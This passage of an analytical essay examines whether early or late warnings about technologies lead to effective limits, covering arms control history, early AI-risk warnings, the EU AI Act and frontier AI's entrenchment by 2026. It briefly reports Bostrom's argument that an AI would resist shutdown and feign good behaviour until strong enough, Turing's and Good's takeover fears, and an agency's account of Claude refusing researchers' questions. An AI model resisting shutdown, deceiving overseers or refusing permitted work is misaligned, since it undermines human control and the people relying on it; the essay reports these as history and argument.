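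Late warnings may also owe some of their success to disasters. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The ozone hole also fits this account. But states agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit and off the seabed before any such weapon had hurt anyone. A crisis therefore seems to matter more for limits that take away something people already depend on than for limits that forbid something nobody has.

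### How a gap can appear when timing does nothing

Suppose governments' decisions to limit a technology depend only on its value to those who would have to give it up. They limit 80 per cent of low-value technologies and 20 per cent of high-value ones, regardless of when the warning comes. Suppose also that most early warnings concern low-value technologies and most late warnings concern high-value ones.

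| | Low-value technologies | High-value technologies | Limited in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 early warnings | 40, of which 32 limited | 10, of which 2 limited | 34 (68%) |
| 50 late warnings | 10, of which 8 limited | 40, of which 8 limited | 16 (32%) |

Governments limited 80 per cent of the low-value technologies and 20 per cent of the high-value ones, whether the warning came early or late. Timing therefore had no effect, although early warnings appear to have a 36-point higher rate of limits when the two groups are combined.

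There is good reason to expect such an uneven mix. A technology that many people want soon acquires an industry, users or military customers, which leaves little time for an early warning. If nobody wants a technology, it never acquires these, so a warning counts as early even fifty years after the invention. Defining early and late by these markers of entrenchment therefore builds some of the bias into the comparison. Counting years since the invention would remove that part of the bias, but it would treat a forgotten invention the same as a dominant one of the same age.

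The historical cases can be sorted in the same way, by what those in charge seem to have believed at the time.

| | Early warning | Late warning |
|---|---|---|
| Thought cheap to give up | Orbital weapons, seabed weapons, blinding lasers: limits held | American biological weapons, anti-personnel mines for most treaty members: limits held |
| Thought costly to give up | Leaded petrol in 1925, hydrogen bomb: no lasting limit | Bombing from airships in 1907, submarines in 1921, atomic bomb in 1945: no effective limit |

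Timing makes no visible difference within either row, while how much people expected to lose by giving up the technology makes a large difference within each column. This support is weaker than it looks, because the explanation came from the same cases. Some cases also move between rows over time. Leaded petrol and CFCs became easier to give up once substitutes were in sight, and mines became more valuable to Russia's neighbours after 2022. Gas shells fit neither row, since nobody knew in 1899 how valuable they were. A fair test would have somebody rate each technology's value from documents written before the decision, without knowing the outcome.

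### Warnings missing from the record

Lists of historical warnings are also incomplete. Historians study the records of early warnings that led to treaties, but a warning that officials ignored may survive only in a file. In the example above, 34 of the 50 early warnings led to limits. If historians knew of all 34 but only half of the 16 that failed, they would put the success rate at 81 per cent (34 of 42) instead of 68.

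Disasters create the opposite bias. After a technology has done great harm, people search the archives for early warnings, and any they find failed to prevent that harm. Lucy Deane's 1898 report on asbestos is famous because asbestos went on to kill so many people. When an early limit prevents harm, the warning behind it may look like a false alarm.

Some warnings are false alarms. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson recalls a debate about particle accelerators on Long Island and near Geneva. A few experts feared that colliding heavy nuclei might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. After specialists assessed the danger, the experiments went ahead and nothing happened. A tally of limits would count this warning as a failure, although letting the experiments proceed seems to have been right. Parson concedes that when so little is known, a good outcome could also be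 luck. Early warnings rest on thinner evidence, so more of them are probably mistaken. Officials who judged every warning correctly might therefore reject a larger share of early warnings than late ones, which would lower the early success rate.

Other technologies fail even without a rule against them. The 1976 environmental convention covers deliberately triggered earthquakes, for example, and no one is known to be able to use one as a weapon. States have kept to the convention, but they might have behaved the same way without it.

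Comparing early and late attempts to limit the same technology, as with gas, partly avoids the problem of value. But if an early limit works, nobody needs to propose a late one, so technologies with both kinds of attempt are mostly those whose early limits failed. The record of gas shows that a late limit can outdo an early one, but not that this is usual.

### Objections to the dilemma itself

So far the comparison has assumed, following Collingridge, that people know too little about a technology early on and face resistance to controlling it later. Parson questions both assumptions. He treats what people know about a risk and how much power they have to control it as separate conditions that vary from one risk to another.

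| Kind of risk | Examples | What people know | Power to control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Managed fairly well** | | | |
| New technology, familiar kind of harm | Exhaust gases, industrial waste | A good deal | Contested, but grows with time |
| Rare accidents in complex systems | Nuclear power, airliners | Little at first | Strong, with few operators and layered safeguards |
| Extreme risks from research itself | Recombinant DNA, particle colliders | Very little | Strong, through funders and small research communities |
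| **Managed with difficulty** | | | |
| Newly discovered kind of harm | Smog, acid rain, ozone loss | Little and disputed | Weak, because the cause is already in wide use |
| Harm that depends on how people respond | Smartphones, genetic enhancement | Little | Weak, because rules must reach many users |
| Vaguely defined technologies | AI, nanotechnology, synthetic biology | Little, and varied | Weak, because rules miss their target |

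A new technology can cause a familiar kind of harm. A new type of engine still burns fuel, and chemists can work out what its exhaust contains before the engine is sold. Parson says most of the environmental and safety successes of the previous forty years involved technologies like this. He concludes that the discovery of a new kind of harm predicts difficulty and delay better than the newness of the technology does. This fits the quick ban on blinding lasers, which injure in a familiar way. It also fits the long dispute over leaded petrol, because Parson counts harm at doses once thought safe as a new kind of harm.

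Waiting does not always bring knowledge, either. Parson describes work by the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries, where nobody is sure how many fish the fleets can safely take. The ecologists argue that political pressure pushes officials to settle each doubt in favour of a larger catch. If so, waiting for evidence brings decades of optimistic guesses, much as the lead industry's research did between 1926 and 1965.

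The case of nuclear power is harder to settle. Collingridge saw it as the clearest example of his dilemma, while Parson counts it a success because it has killed few people. Parson cites estimates of about 35 early deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl accident and some 4,000 later cancer deaths, against 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired power stations in 2010 alone. They could both be right, because Collingridge's complaint was that reactors are hard to abandon, and a low death toll does not make them easier to abandon. Parson leaves out nuclear waste and the diversion of material to weapons, which he regards as unresolved.

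Parson's point about vague definitions applies most directly to AI, which was on his list when he wrote in 2016. A single name can cover many activities that do harm in different ways, or do none. Public debate then polarises over the name, and a rule written for it catches harmless activities while missing dangerous ones. Researchers can also get around a fixed definition, as they did with laws against cloning and stem-cell research. Scharre and Lamberth make a similar argument about weapons, saying that "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas" and resembles a pledge by nineteenth-century armies to use no industrial technology.

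This obstacle does not depend on when the warning comes. If anything, it may shrink as the technology matures, because lawmakers can describe an existing product more precisely than a future one. Scharre and Lamberth note that treaties on mines and cluster munitions could use complicated definitions because the weapons already existed. For new weapons, they advise rules about a weapon's intended effect, as in the laser protocol, since technical details are likely to change. A rule can also avoid the word and apply to something countable, such as the specialised chips that AI systems run on.

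In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt note that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. They also object that he treats control as something outsiders, such as politicians, impose on a process that runs by itself, even though researchers take part in the process and can steer it. They argue that much modern research is driven by purposes from the beginning, so people can debate what a project is for when funders set the agenda, long before anybody knows its effects.

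Judging a technology early by its purpose helps when the harm is the purpose, or close to it, but gives little protection against side effects. A blinding laser is meant to blind, so anyone could judge its purpose from the start. Leaded petrol was meant to stop engines knocking, and CFCs to cool food safely, so people debating their purposes early on would have approved both.

According to *Moral dilemmas of animal production systems*, experts sometimes use a version of the dilemma as an excuse to keep future users out of decisions. They say they would gladly consult users early, but give them too little concrete information to respond to. This treats users as the last people to be involved, although the people who will live with a technology are already involved at the start. Workers can also be involved early. In 1924, men fell ill while making lead additive for gasoline, which was evidence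 of harm well before most motorists had bought any.

In *A forensics of wishing*, Nordmann objects to treating the dilemma as a problem to be solved, because this assumes that people can design the future like an artefact. His objection is stronger against schemes for steering technology than against a historical comparison, which only needs to establish what followed each warning. Still, past success rates need not hold in the future. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* argues that the dilemma arises from human decisions and institutions and is not a "static, universal constant". A government with better ways of gathering evidence or changing its rules might do better than its predecessors with early or late warnings.

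### What remains of the claim about timing

A technology's age matters less than how much people depend on it. The law-of-war scholar Sean Watts, whose criteria Scharre and Lamberth summarise, treats novelty and deployment as separate factors. He finds that attempts to regulate new weapons have a mixed record, while widely deployed weapons tend to resist regulation. Scharre and Lamberth plausibly suggest that a pre-emptive ban can be easier because the armed forces do not yet rely on the weapon and no government department has a stake in keeping it. But states may refuse to give up a weapon before they know its value, and they may not understand how terrible it is until somebody uses it.

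Delay still does harm even if it does not change the chance of a limit. While governments wait, the technology does more damage and more people build their plans around it, so an eventual limit is more disruptive and undoes less of the damage. Britain's asbestos ban counts as a success if the only measure is whether a limit followed the warning, but it came a century later.

Measuring the effect of timing alone would require warnings whose dates had little to do with the technology's value. Clair Patterson's 1965 warning about lead is an example, because it came out of his work on the age of the Earth and could as easily have come twenty years earlier or later. A collection of such accidental discoveries would be small, but less open to the selection problem than a list of treaties.

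Timing should matter least when a technology will never be worth much or is obviously valuable from the start. Governments can ban the first kind at any date. With the second kind, as with the hydrogen bomb for the American military, an early warning meets the same resistance as a late one. An early warning helps most when a technology will become valuable but nobody can tell yet. The delegates at The Hague in 1899 were in roughly that position with balloons and gas shells, but their limits did not last once governments found, or hoped, that the weapons were useful. The recombinant DNA rules did survive when biotechnology became an industry, but only after officials had loosened them.

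## What became of the warnings about AI that came before the industry?

Warnings that thinking machines might escape human control go back to 1951, when the world had only a handful of computers. Over the next seventy years they led to research grants but no binding limit on AI. By the founders' account, they also helped create two of the laboratories that now lead the field.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

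Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose theory underlies the modern computer, warned about intelligent machines in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk for a BBC radio programme. He argued that machines able to learn from experience would soon surpass human abilities. They would not die, and they could improve their thinking by talking to one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He expected opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He was addressing radio listeners and a panel of academics, and he did not call for any rules.

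The American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, gave a fuller argument. He disputed the common belief that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put into it. His counterexample was a checkers (draughts) program that reviewed its past games and changed how much weight it gave to each feature of the board. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat the man who wrote it. He added that machines work faster than people can follow, so even a person who is able to stop one may learn too late that something is going wrong.

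Wiener concluded that people must be sure beforehand that they really want the purpose they give a machine. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it. A machine trained on war games might win on points but destroy the country it was defending.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written a famous checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). But the danger Wiener described does not require a machine with a will, because the bottle factory in his example ruins its owner by doing exactly what he told it to do.

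Samuel's view was more common among engineers and in the business press. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, told *Fortune* readers that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of its data and program. Years later Samuel, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, praised one of Wiener's earlier papers as level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 article. Newspapers did notice Wiener, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a clipping headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil". However, his requests were modest, and no legislature could have turned them into law. In the *U.S. News & World Report* interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he blamed the danger on intellectual laziness. In *Science* he asked researchers to imagine where their new powers might lead and to stop assuming that faster is better.

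I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, added the idea that AI could improve itself. In a 1959 lecture, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he reasoned that a good enough machine could design a better one, which would start an "explosion". The result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected the first such machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, an accurate guess about today's leading models. In his best-known sentence, he called it the last invention that people need ever make. Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers usually leave out the condition Good attached, that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

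They also tend to leave out the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good thus gave a warning and a reason to hurry in the same paper, as Frisch and Peierls had done with the atomic bomb. Barrat found that Good had changed his mind in a 1998 autobiographical note that he never read out in public. In it, Good suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", and thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

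These three warnings were early if the technology is a machine that can outthink people. They look later if the technology is the computer, since by 1965 IBM was a huge company and American air defence relied on its machines. But nobody was asking to limit computers, and by the mid-1960s critics of AI could point to stalled work on translation, problem solving and pattern recognition. In 1973 the British government cut its support for AI after the mathematician James Lighthill reported that the field had not delivered what it promised. AI lost funding because of its poor results, and fear that it would succeed played no visible part.

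### Warnings that helped to found laboratories

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to bring about superhuman AI sooner. Within a few years he decided that such an AI would probably be disastrous unless its makers first learned how to give it the right goals, and the institute turned to that problem. In a 2008 book chapter he judged any strategy unworkable if a single group could defeat it by refusing to cooperate, and he put his hopes in technical work that a small team could do.

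The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought similar arguments to a wide audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that an AI pursuing almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and to prevent people from switching it off, and that it might behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. He believed that if research continued at all, somebody would eventually build whatever was possible to build. He therefore recommended speeding up work on control and slowing more dangerous work, and did not propose a ban.

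In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, published an open letter asking for research to make AI reliable and beneficial. Thousands of people signed it, including Stephen Hawking and the founders of DeepMind, a London AI company. Money for that research followed. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million, and that summer it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects.

These warnings also drew people into building AI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. Another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, has said he met Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind, through the Singularity Institute's annual conference. Musk recommended Bostrom's book in 2014, called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and co-founded OpenAI in December 2015. He has since said he did so because Google, which had bought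 DeepMind, was not careful enough. Sam Altman, another co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

A May 2015 email from Altman to Musk, which later emerged in court, shows how a warning became a reason to build AI. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing it, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. This resembles the reasoning that followed Szilard's failed appeal for secrecy, except that here the feared rival was a company.

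Two months earlier, Altman had written on his blog that governments should regulate the development of superhuman AI and require safeguards. In 2017, Musk told American state governors that if government waited to react to AI, it would act too late. Neither proposal became a bill. Also in 2017, researchers and company leaders met at Asilomar, where biologists had gathered in 1975, and adopted 23 principles, including strict control of AI that improves itself, but no funder or government required anyone to follow them.

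Part of the explanation is that most campaigners thought a ban impossible and needed the goodwill of AI researchers. Public ridicule was another obstacle. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) recorded that an American think tank had called Musk and Hawking "fear-mongering luddites", and complained that such attacks treated the whole debate as illegitimate. Eden ran a think tank devoted to the subject, so he was not neutral. But he also criticised his own side, whose writers used "singularity" both for runaway AI and for humans who upgrade their own minds, and he found that participants were unclear what "artificial intelligence" meant. A lawmaker acting on the warnings would first have had to decide what to regulate.

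### The campaign against autonomous weapons

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published a second letter, this one asking for a ban on offensive weapons that choose and attack targets beyond meaningful human control. Thousands of AI researchers eventually signed it. The letter predicted that such weapons were years away, not decades.

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that the person who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when. Some of these weapons contain no AI, and many military drones are not autonomous weapons. In 2015 navies already had guns that fired automatically at incoming missiles, and Israel had exported a drone that hunted radars on its own. The letter was therefore an early warning about AI weapons that hunt people, but a late one about weapons that attack automatically.

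States had begun discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that contains the blinding laser protocol. Its members decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal. In 2019 they agreed on eleven guiding principles, none of them binding. Meanwhile, United Nations investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones able to attack without a link to an operator, though the investigators did not establish that any had done so. In Ukraine, both sides developed drones that could steer themselves to a target after jamming cut their radio link.

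The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for an agreement on autonomous weapons. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) says that the expert group adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report contained elements for a future instrument but left open what legal form the instrument would take. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners urged states to negotiate a treaty within a year, before the weapons "become entrenched in military practice".

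The treaty's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement but conceded that it might have fallen short.

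The protocol on blinding lasers came nine years after Sweden and Switzerland first warned about them. After more than twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons, formal treaty negotiations have not begun. Rebecca Crootof doubted that the laser ban was a good precedent, and events so far support her. The consensus of September 2026 suggests that defining autonomous weapons is no longer the main obstacle, although states that agree on "elements" can still disagree about wording. But the weapons' military value has grown. A treaty in 2028 would restrict weapons that some armies already use in war, more than a decade after the warning that led to it.

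### A law drafted before ChatGPT

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act mostly sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. It classed others, such as sorting job applicants or judging creditworthiness, as high-risk, and required the makers of those systems to meet safety and documentation requirements before selling them. Most other systems faced few duties or none.

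The draft responded to harms that people had already seen, such as biased or unexplained decisions. It came late for that kind of AI, since a large industry was already selling it. Although the draft came early for general-purpose models, it did not mention them. OpenAI had been offering one, GPT-3, to selected developers for ten months. GPT-3 could write almost any kind of text, including poems, legal briefs and rejection letters, so it had no single intended purpose and fitted none of the draft's categories.

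EU governments noticed the gap before the public did and began to discuss general-purpose systems in late 2021. On 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they agreed to extend some of the high-risk duties to such systems and to settle the details later. The European Parliament added duties for the underlying models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on the models and asked for codes of conduct instead. The French government was protecting Mistral, a Paris company only seven months old, which with that support could resist regulation almost as well as an old industry.

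Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023, and the EU adopted the act in 2024. Makers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the law presumes it poses a systemic risk. Its maker must then run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce the risks found, and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, before the main duties for high-risk systems, which had been in the draft from the beginning.

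*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* presents the EU AI Act as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma because it regulates early and can adapt. One of its examples is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which a company can test a system before selling it and the authorities can halt the test if it endangers people. Companies that follow the agreed plan avoid fines. Sandboxes should help officials learn about a particular product, but they did not reveal the gap in the 2021 draft. Legislators fixed that by rewriting the bill after seeing GPT-3 and then ChatGPT. If the act had passed in 2021, they would have had to amend it while the industry grew.

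The early draft still helped, because the EU had a bill, a staff and years of argument ready when ChatGPT arrived. The United States had no comparable bill under way, and its government responded with voluntary commitments from companies and an executive order, which the next president revoked. A law written early can therefore shorten the delay even if it is wrong about its subject, as long as lawmakers can easily change it. The EU act sets only mild limits. It does not stop anyone from training a larger model, and it exempts military uses.

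### The letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4 and less than four months after it released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter proposed that laboratories and outside experts use the time to write shared safety rules, with compliance checked by independent auditors. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. More than 1,000 people signed at first, and over 30,000 eventually, including Elon Musk and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

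No company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Altman said that the letter lacked technical detail and that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter's date. Some researchers who study bias and exploitation objected that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and neglected harms that companies were already causing. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, and called for an indefinite worldwide halt.

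The letter did have some influence in Brussels. In April twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act replied that they shared some of its concerns and promised rules for very powerful AI. The Parliament set out duties for models two months later, though its members had already been discussing them.

The letter could reasonably be called either early or late. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users by January 2023, but few people would have suffered serious loss if it had vanished that spring, and no army depended on it. The industry was further along, since Microsoft had committed billions of dollars to OpenAI and Google was rushing to release a rival. The letter asked companies to stop when each had reason to fear that the others would continue. The biologists of 1974 had faced a similar temptation to continue, but most of them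 depended on one funder.

### Was the early period wasted?

The answer depends on what a rule could have named at each stage.

| Period | What a rule could have named | Evidence of harm from general-purpose AI | Markers firmly present for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–2011 | Nothing that existed | Argument only | None |
| 2012–2019 | Neural networks, most of them harmless | Argument, and experiments with small systems | None |
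| 2020 to November 2022 | Training runs above a certain size | Errors, bias and some misuse | None |
| March 2023 | Models more powerful than GPT-4 | The same, on a larger scale | Industry, arguably |

For most of this history, limiting AI was not practical. The biologists of 1974 had little proof of harm either, but they could name two kinds of experiment that everyone should postpone. Wiener and Good could not have done the same, because nobody knew which line of research would lead to the machines they feared. A rule against learning machines in 1960 would have stopped a checkers program. Even in 2014, a rule against neural networks would have covered speech recognition and photo search. Collingridge's argument is about not knowing what harms a technology will cause. The early critics of AI had described a possible harm quite clearly, but they could not identify the technology that would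 cause it.

That changed in 2020. In January researchers at OpenAI published measurements showing that language models improve predictably as developers increase their size, training data and training computation. GPT-3 followed within months and fitted the pattern. Regulators could then have set a threshold for training computation, as the EU did four years later, and the chips and data centres involved were expensive enough that regulators could have found them. For almost three years, regulators could have written a rule that identified the technology before any of the three markers was firmly present.

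Hardly anyone with influence publicly asked for a limit in those years. Many of the people who worried most about advanced AI worked at the laboratories or hoped to stay close enough to guide them. A strict cap would also have been hard to defend. Freezing models at the size of GPT-3 would have blocked many useful systems, and the models that came next did not cause the catastrophe that Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared. The evidence could have supported a smaller measure, such as requiring companies to report large training runs and let outsiders test the results. That would have cost a few companies very little, and a government could have dropped it if the fears had proved unfounded. Governments and campaigners wasted those three years, not the whole seven decades before ChatGPT.

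## How entrenched is frontier AI at the end of 2026?

By December 2026 frontier AI has a huge industry and more than a billion users, and American forces have used it in a war, so a warning about the technology as a whole is late. It is harder to judge how difficult the technology would be to control, because companies have not yet spent much of the money they have promised, customers switch easily between suppliers, and the US government briefly forced one company to withdraw its newest models in June.

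### The industry

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American laboratories, took in about $27 billion between them in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, an article on the company's revised prospectus. That is more than three and a half times the $4.59 billion it took in during all of 2025 (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*). OpenAI took in $10 billion, according to an unnamed person cited by Bloomberg in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, and its finance chief has since given the same figure.

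The sum is rough, because the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, and it is unaudited. An American prospectus must contain audited annual accounts, but its quarterly figures are normally unaudited, and OpenAI, a private company, publishes no accounts.

Anthropic came close to breaking even, with an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue, according to a report by The Information summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Its growth may also have stalled. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the company's sales pace did not change in the two months through November, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below its own projections.

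On 19 November Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to sell shares to the public. It raised more than $107 billion, including private sales to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) calls the listing the largest in history. At the end of the first day the company was worth about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting shares it has promised but not yet issued, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

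The listing widens the group of people who would lose from a strict limit. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that funds tracking share indexes will buy up to 30 per cent of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Those funds hold the savings of many people who never chose to invest in AI. Anthropic's private investors include Nvidia, Broadcom and TSMC, which design or make the chips it needs, so they stand to lose both a customer and an investment if its business shrinks.

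The largest investments are in buildings and chips. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates from company reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, and plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. These totals include warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, so they overstate the companies' spending on frontier AI.

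Anthropic owns few data centres, but by 30 September it had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. One contract obliges it to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and another up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. In the same filing, Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

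These commitments raise the control cost before the data centres exist. Anthropic can honour them only if its sales keep growing fast, and it has told investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models. A law that stopped it from training such models would therefore endanger suppliers and lenders as well as the company. But existing data centres could still run the models that people already have, so a limit on training would cost much less than a limit on use.

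### Users

OpenAI says more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and more than 100 million pay for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Nobody outside the company has checked either figure. The weekly total had already reached 1.2 billion by late September, after growing quickly since August. In Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, an OpenAI manager puts the rise at about 200 million weekly users in two months and says people who once came for help with writing and coding now also ask about their health and money.

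ChatGPT's large user base does not prove that people depend on it. More than nine in ten users pay nothing, and many of them could easily go back to a search engine. Paying users value it at roughly $20 a month or more. OpenAI is also making ChatGPT harder to give up by having it handle more of users' daily tasks. In September it introduced "dots", agents that run all the time, watch a user's email and calendar, and carry out tasks on websites. With permission, they can sign in to the user's accounts and make purchases, but the user must confirm each payment.

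Businesses have more to lose. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from about 950 a year before, and they included more than half of the 500 largest American companies. Smaller firms are further behind. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that only 37 per cent of companies saw any effect from AI on their profits, the same share as a year earlier. Most firms could therefore probably do without AI today, but software companies have reorganised their work around it and would suffer badly without it.

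Brian Arthur's lock-in model fits these users only in part, since a ChatGPT subscriber gains little when a neighbour subscribes. Customers also move between suppliers. Anthropic's growth slowed from more than 140 per cent in the second quarter to about 47 per cent in the third, while OpenAI cut its prices and its growth accelerated. No single supplier is locked in, but a firm that moves from one laboratory to another still depends on frontier AI, and it would have no supplier to switch to if a government banned all of them.

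### The armed forces

The best evidence on military use comes from the United States. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief for Congress by Harris and Cho, lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the reported uses of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks. In July 2025 it and three other American companies signed contracts with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million each. Even if the department spends the full amount on all four contracts, the total will be less than a thousandth of one year's American defence spending.

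Other armed forces also use frontier models, though less is public about their use. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that the Israeli military was using OpenAI models, supplied through Microsoft, to sift intelligence. Reuters found Chinese military procurement documents that mentioned the Chinese company DeepSeek. The French armed forces ministry has an agreement with Mistral.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department gives a better idea of how much the American military depends on the technology. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and in March the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let it keep Claude out of military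 contracts.

Anthropic sued over both designations. In August a federal judge in California struck down the first as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges thought it reasonable to fear that soldiers could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations, and they did not require proof that Anthropic meant harm. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk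 Designation Upheld* (2026) advises that contractors who use its models are exposed to legal risk until it wins.

The fear that soldiers could die if a model refused an order makes sense only if commanders expect to rely on such models in combat, and they seem to have done so already. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost on the political website Freedom Bunker, cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support American operations in the Iran war even after talks with the company had collapsed. On 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the department no longer used Claude for "war activities".

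The department could exclude Anthropic because it had other suppliers. By 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. The American forces can therefore replace any one laboratory, but they increasingly plan on the assumption that some laboratory will supply them. They still depend on language models less than navies depended on underwater microphones in 1971, since staff officers could plan an operation without a model, though that may no longer be true in a few years.

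The exclusion is also a binding restriction on the use of a frontier model, and the government imposed it because the developer wanted limits. Companies that set conditions on military use now know that they may lose the government as a customer.

### Political weight

Investors and executives have put large sums into elections. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict state AI laws, had raised more than $100 million by early 2026 from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But the AI industry is more divided than the makers of lead additives, who shared one position for forty years. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI rules.

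The White House has lobbied against state AI laws. In Utah a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, proposed HB 286, which would have made the largest developers publish safety plans, report safety incidents within 15 days and face lawsuits if they punished whistleblowers. It would not have stopped anyone from training a model. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable". A House committee had passed it unanimously, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in the June primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, so his voters do not appear to have held the bill against him.

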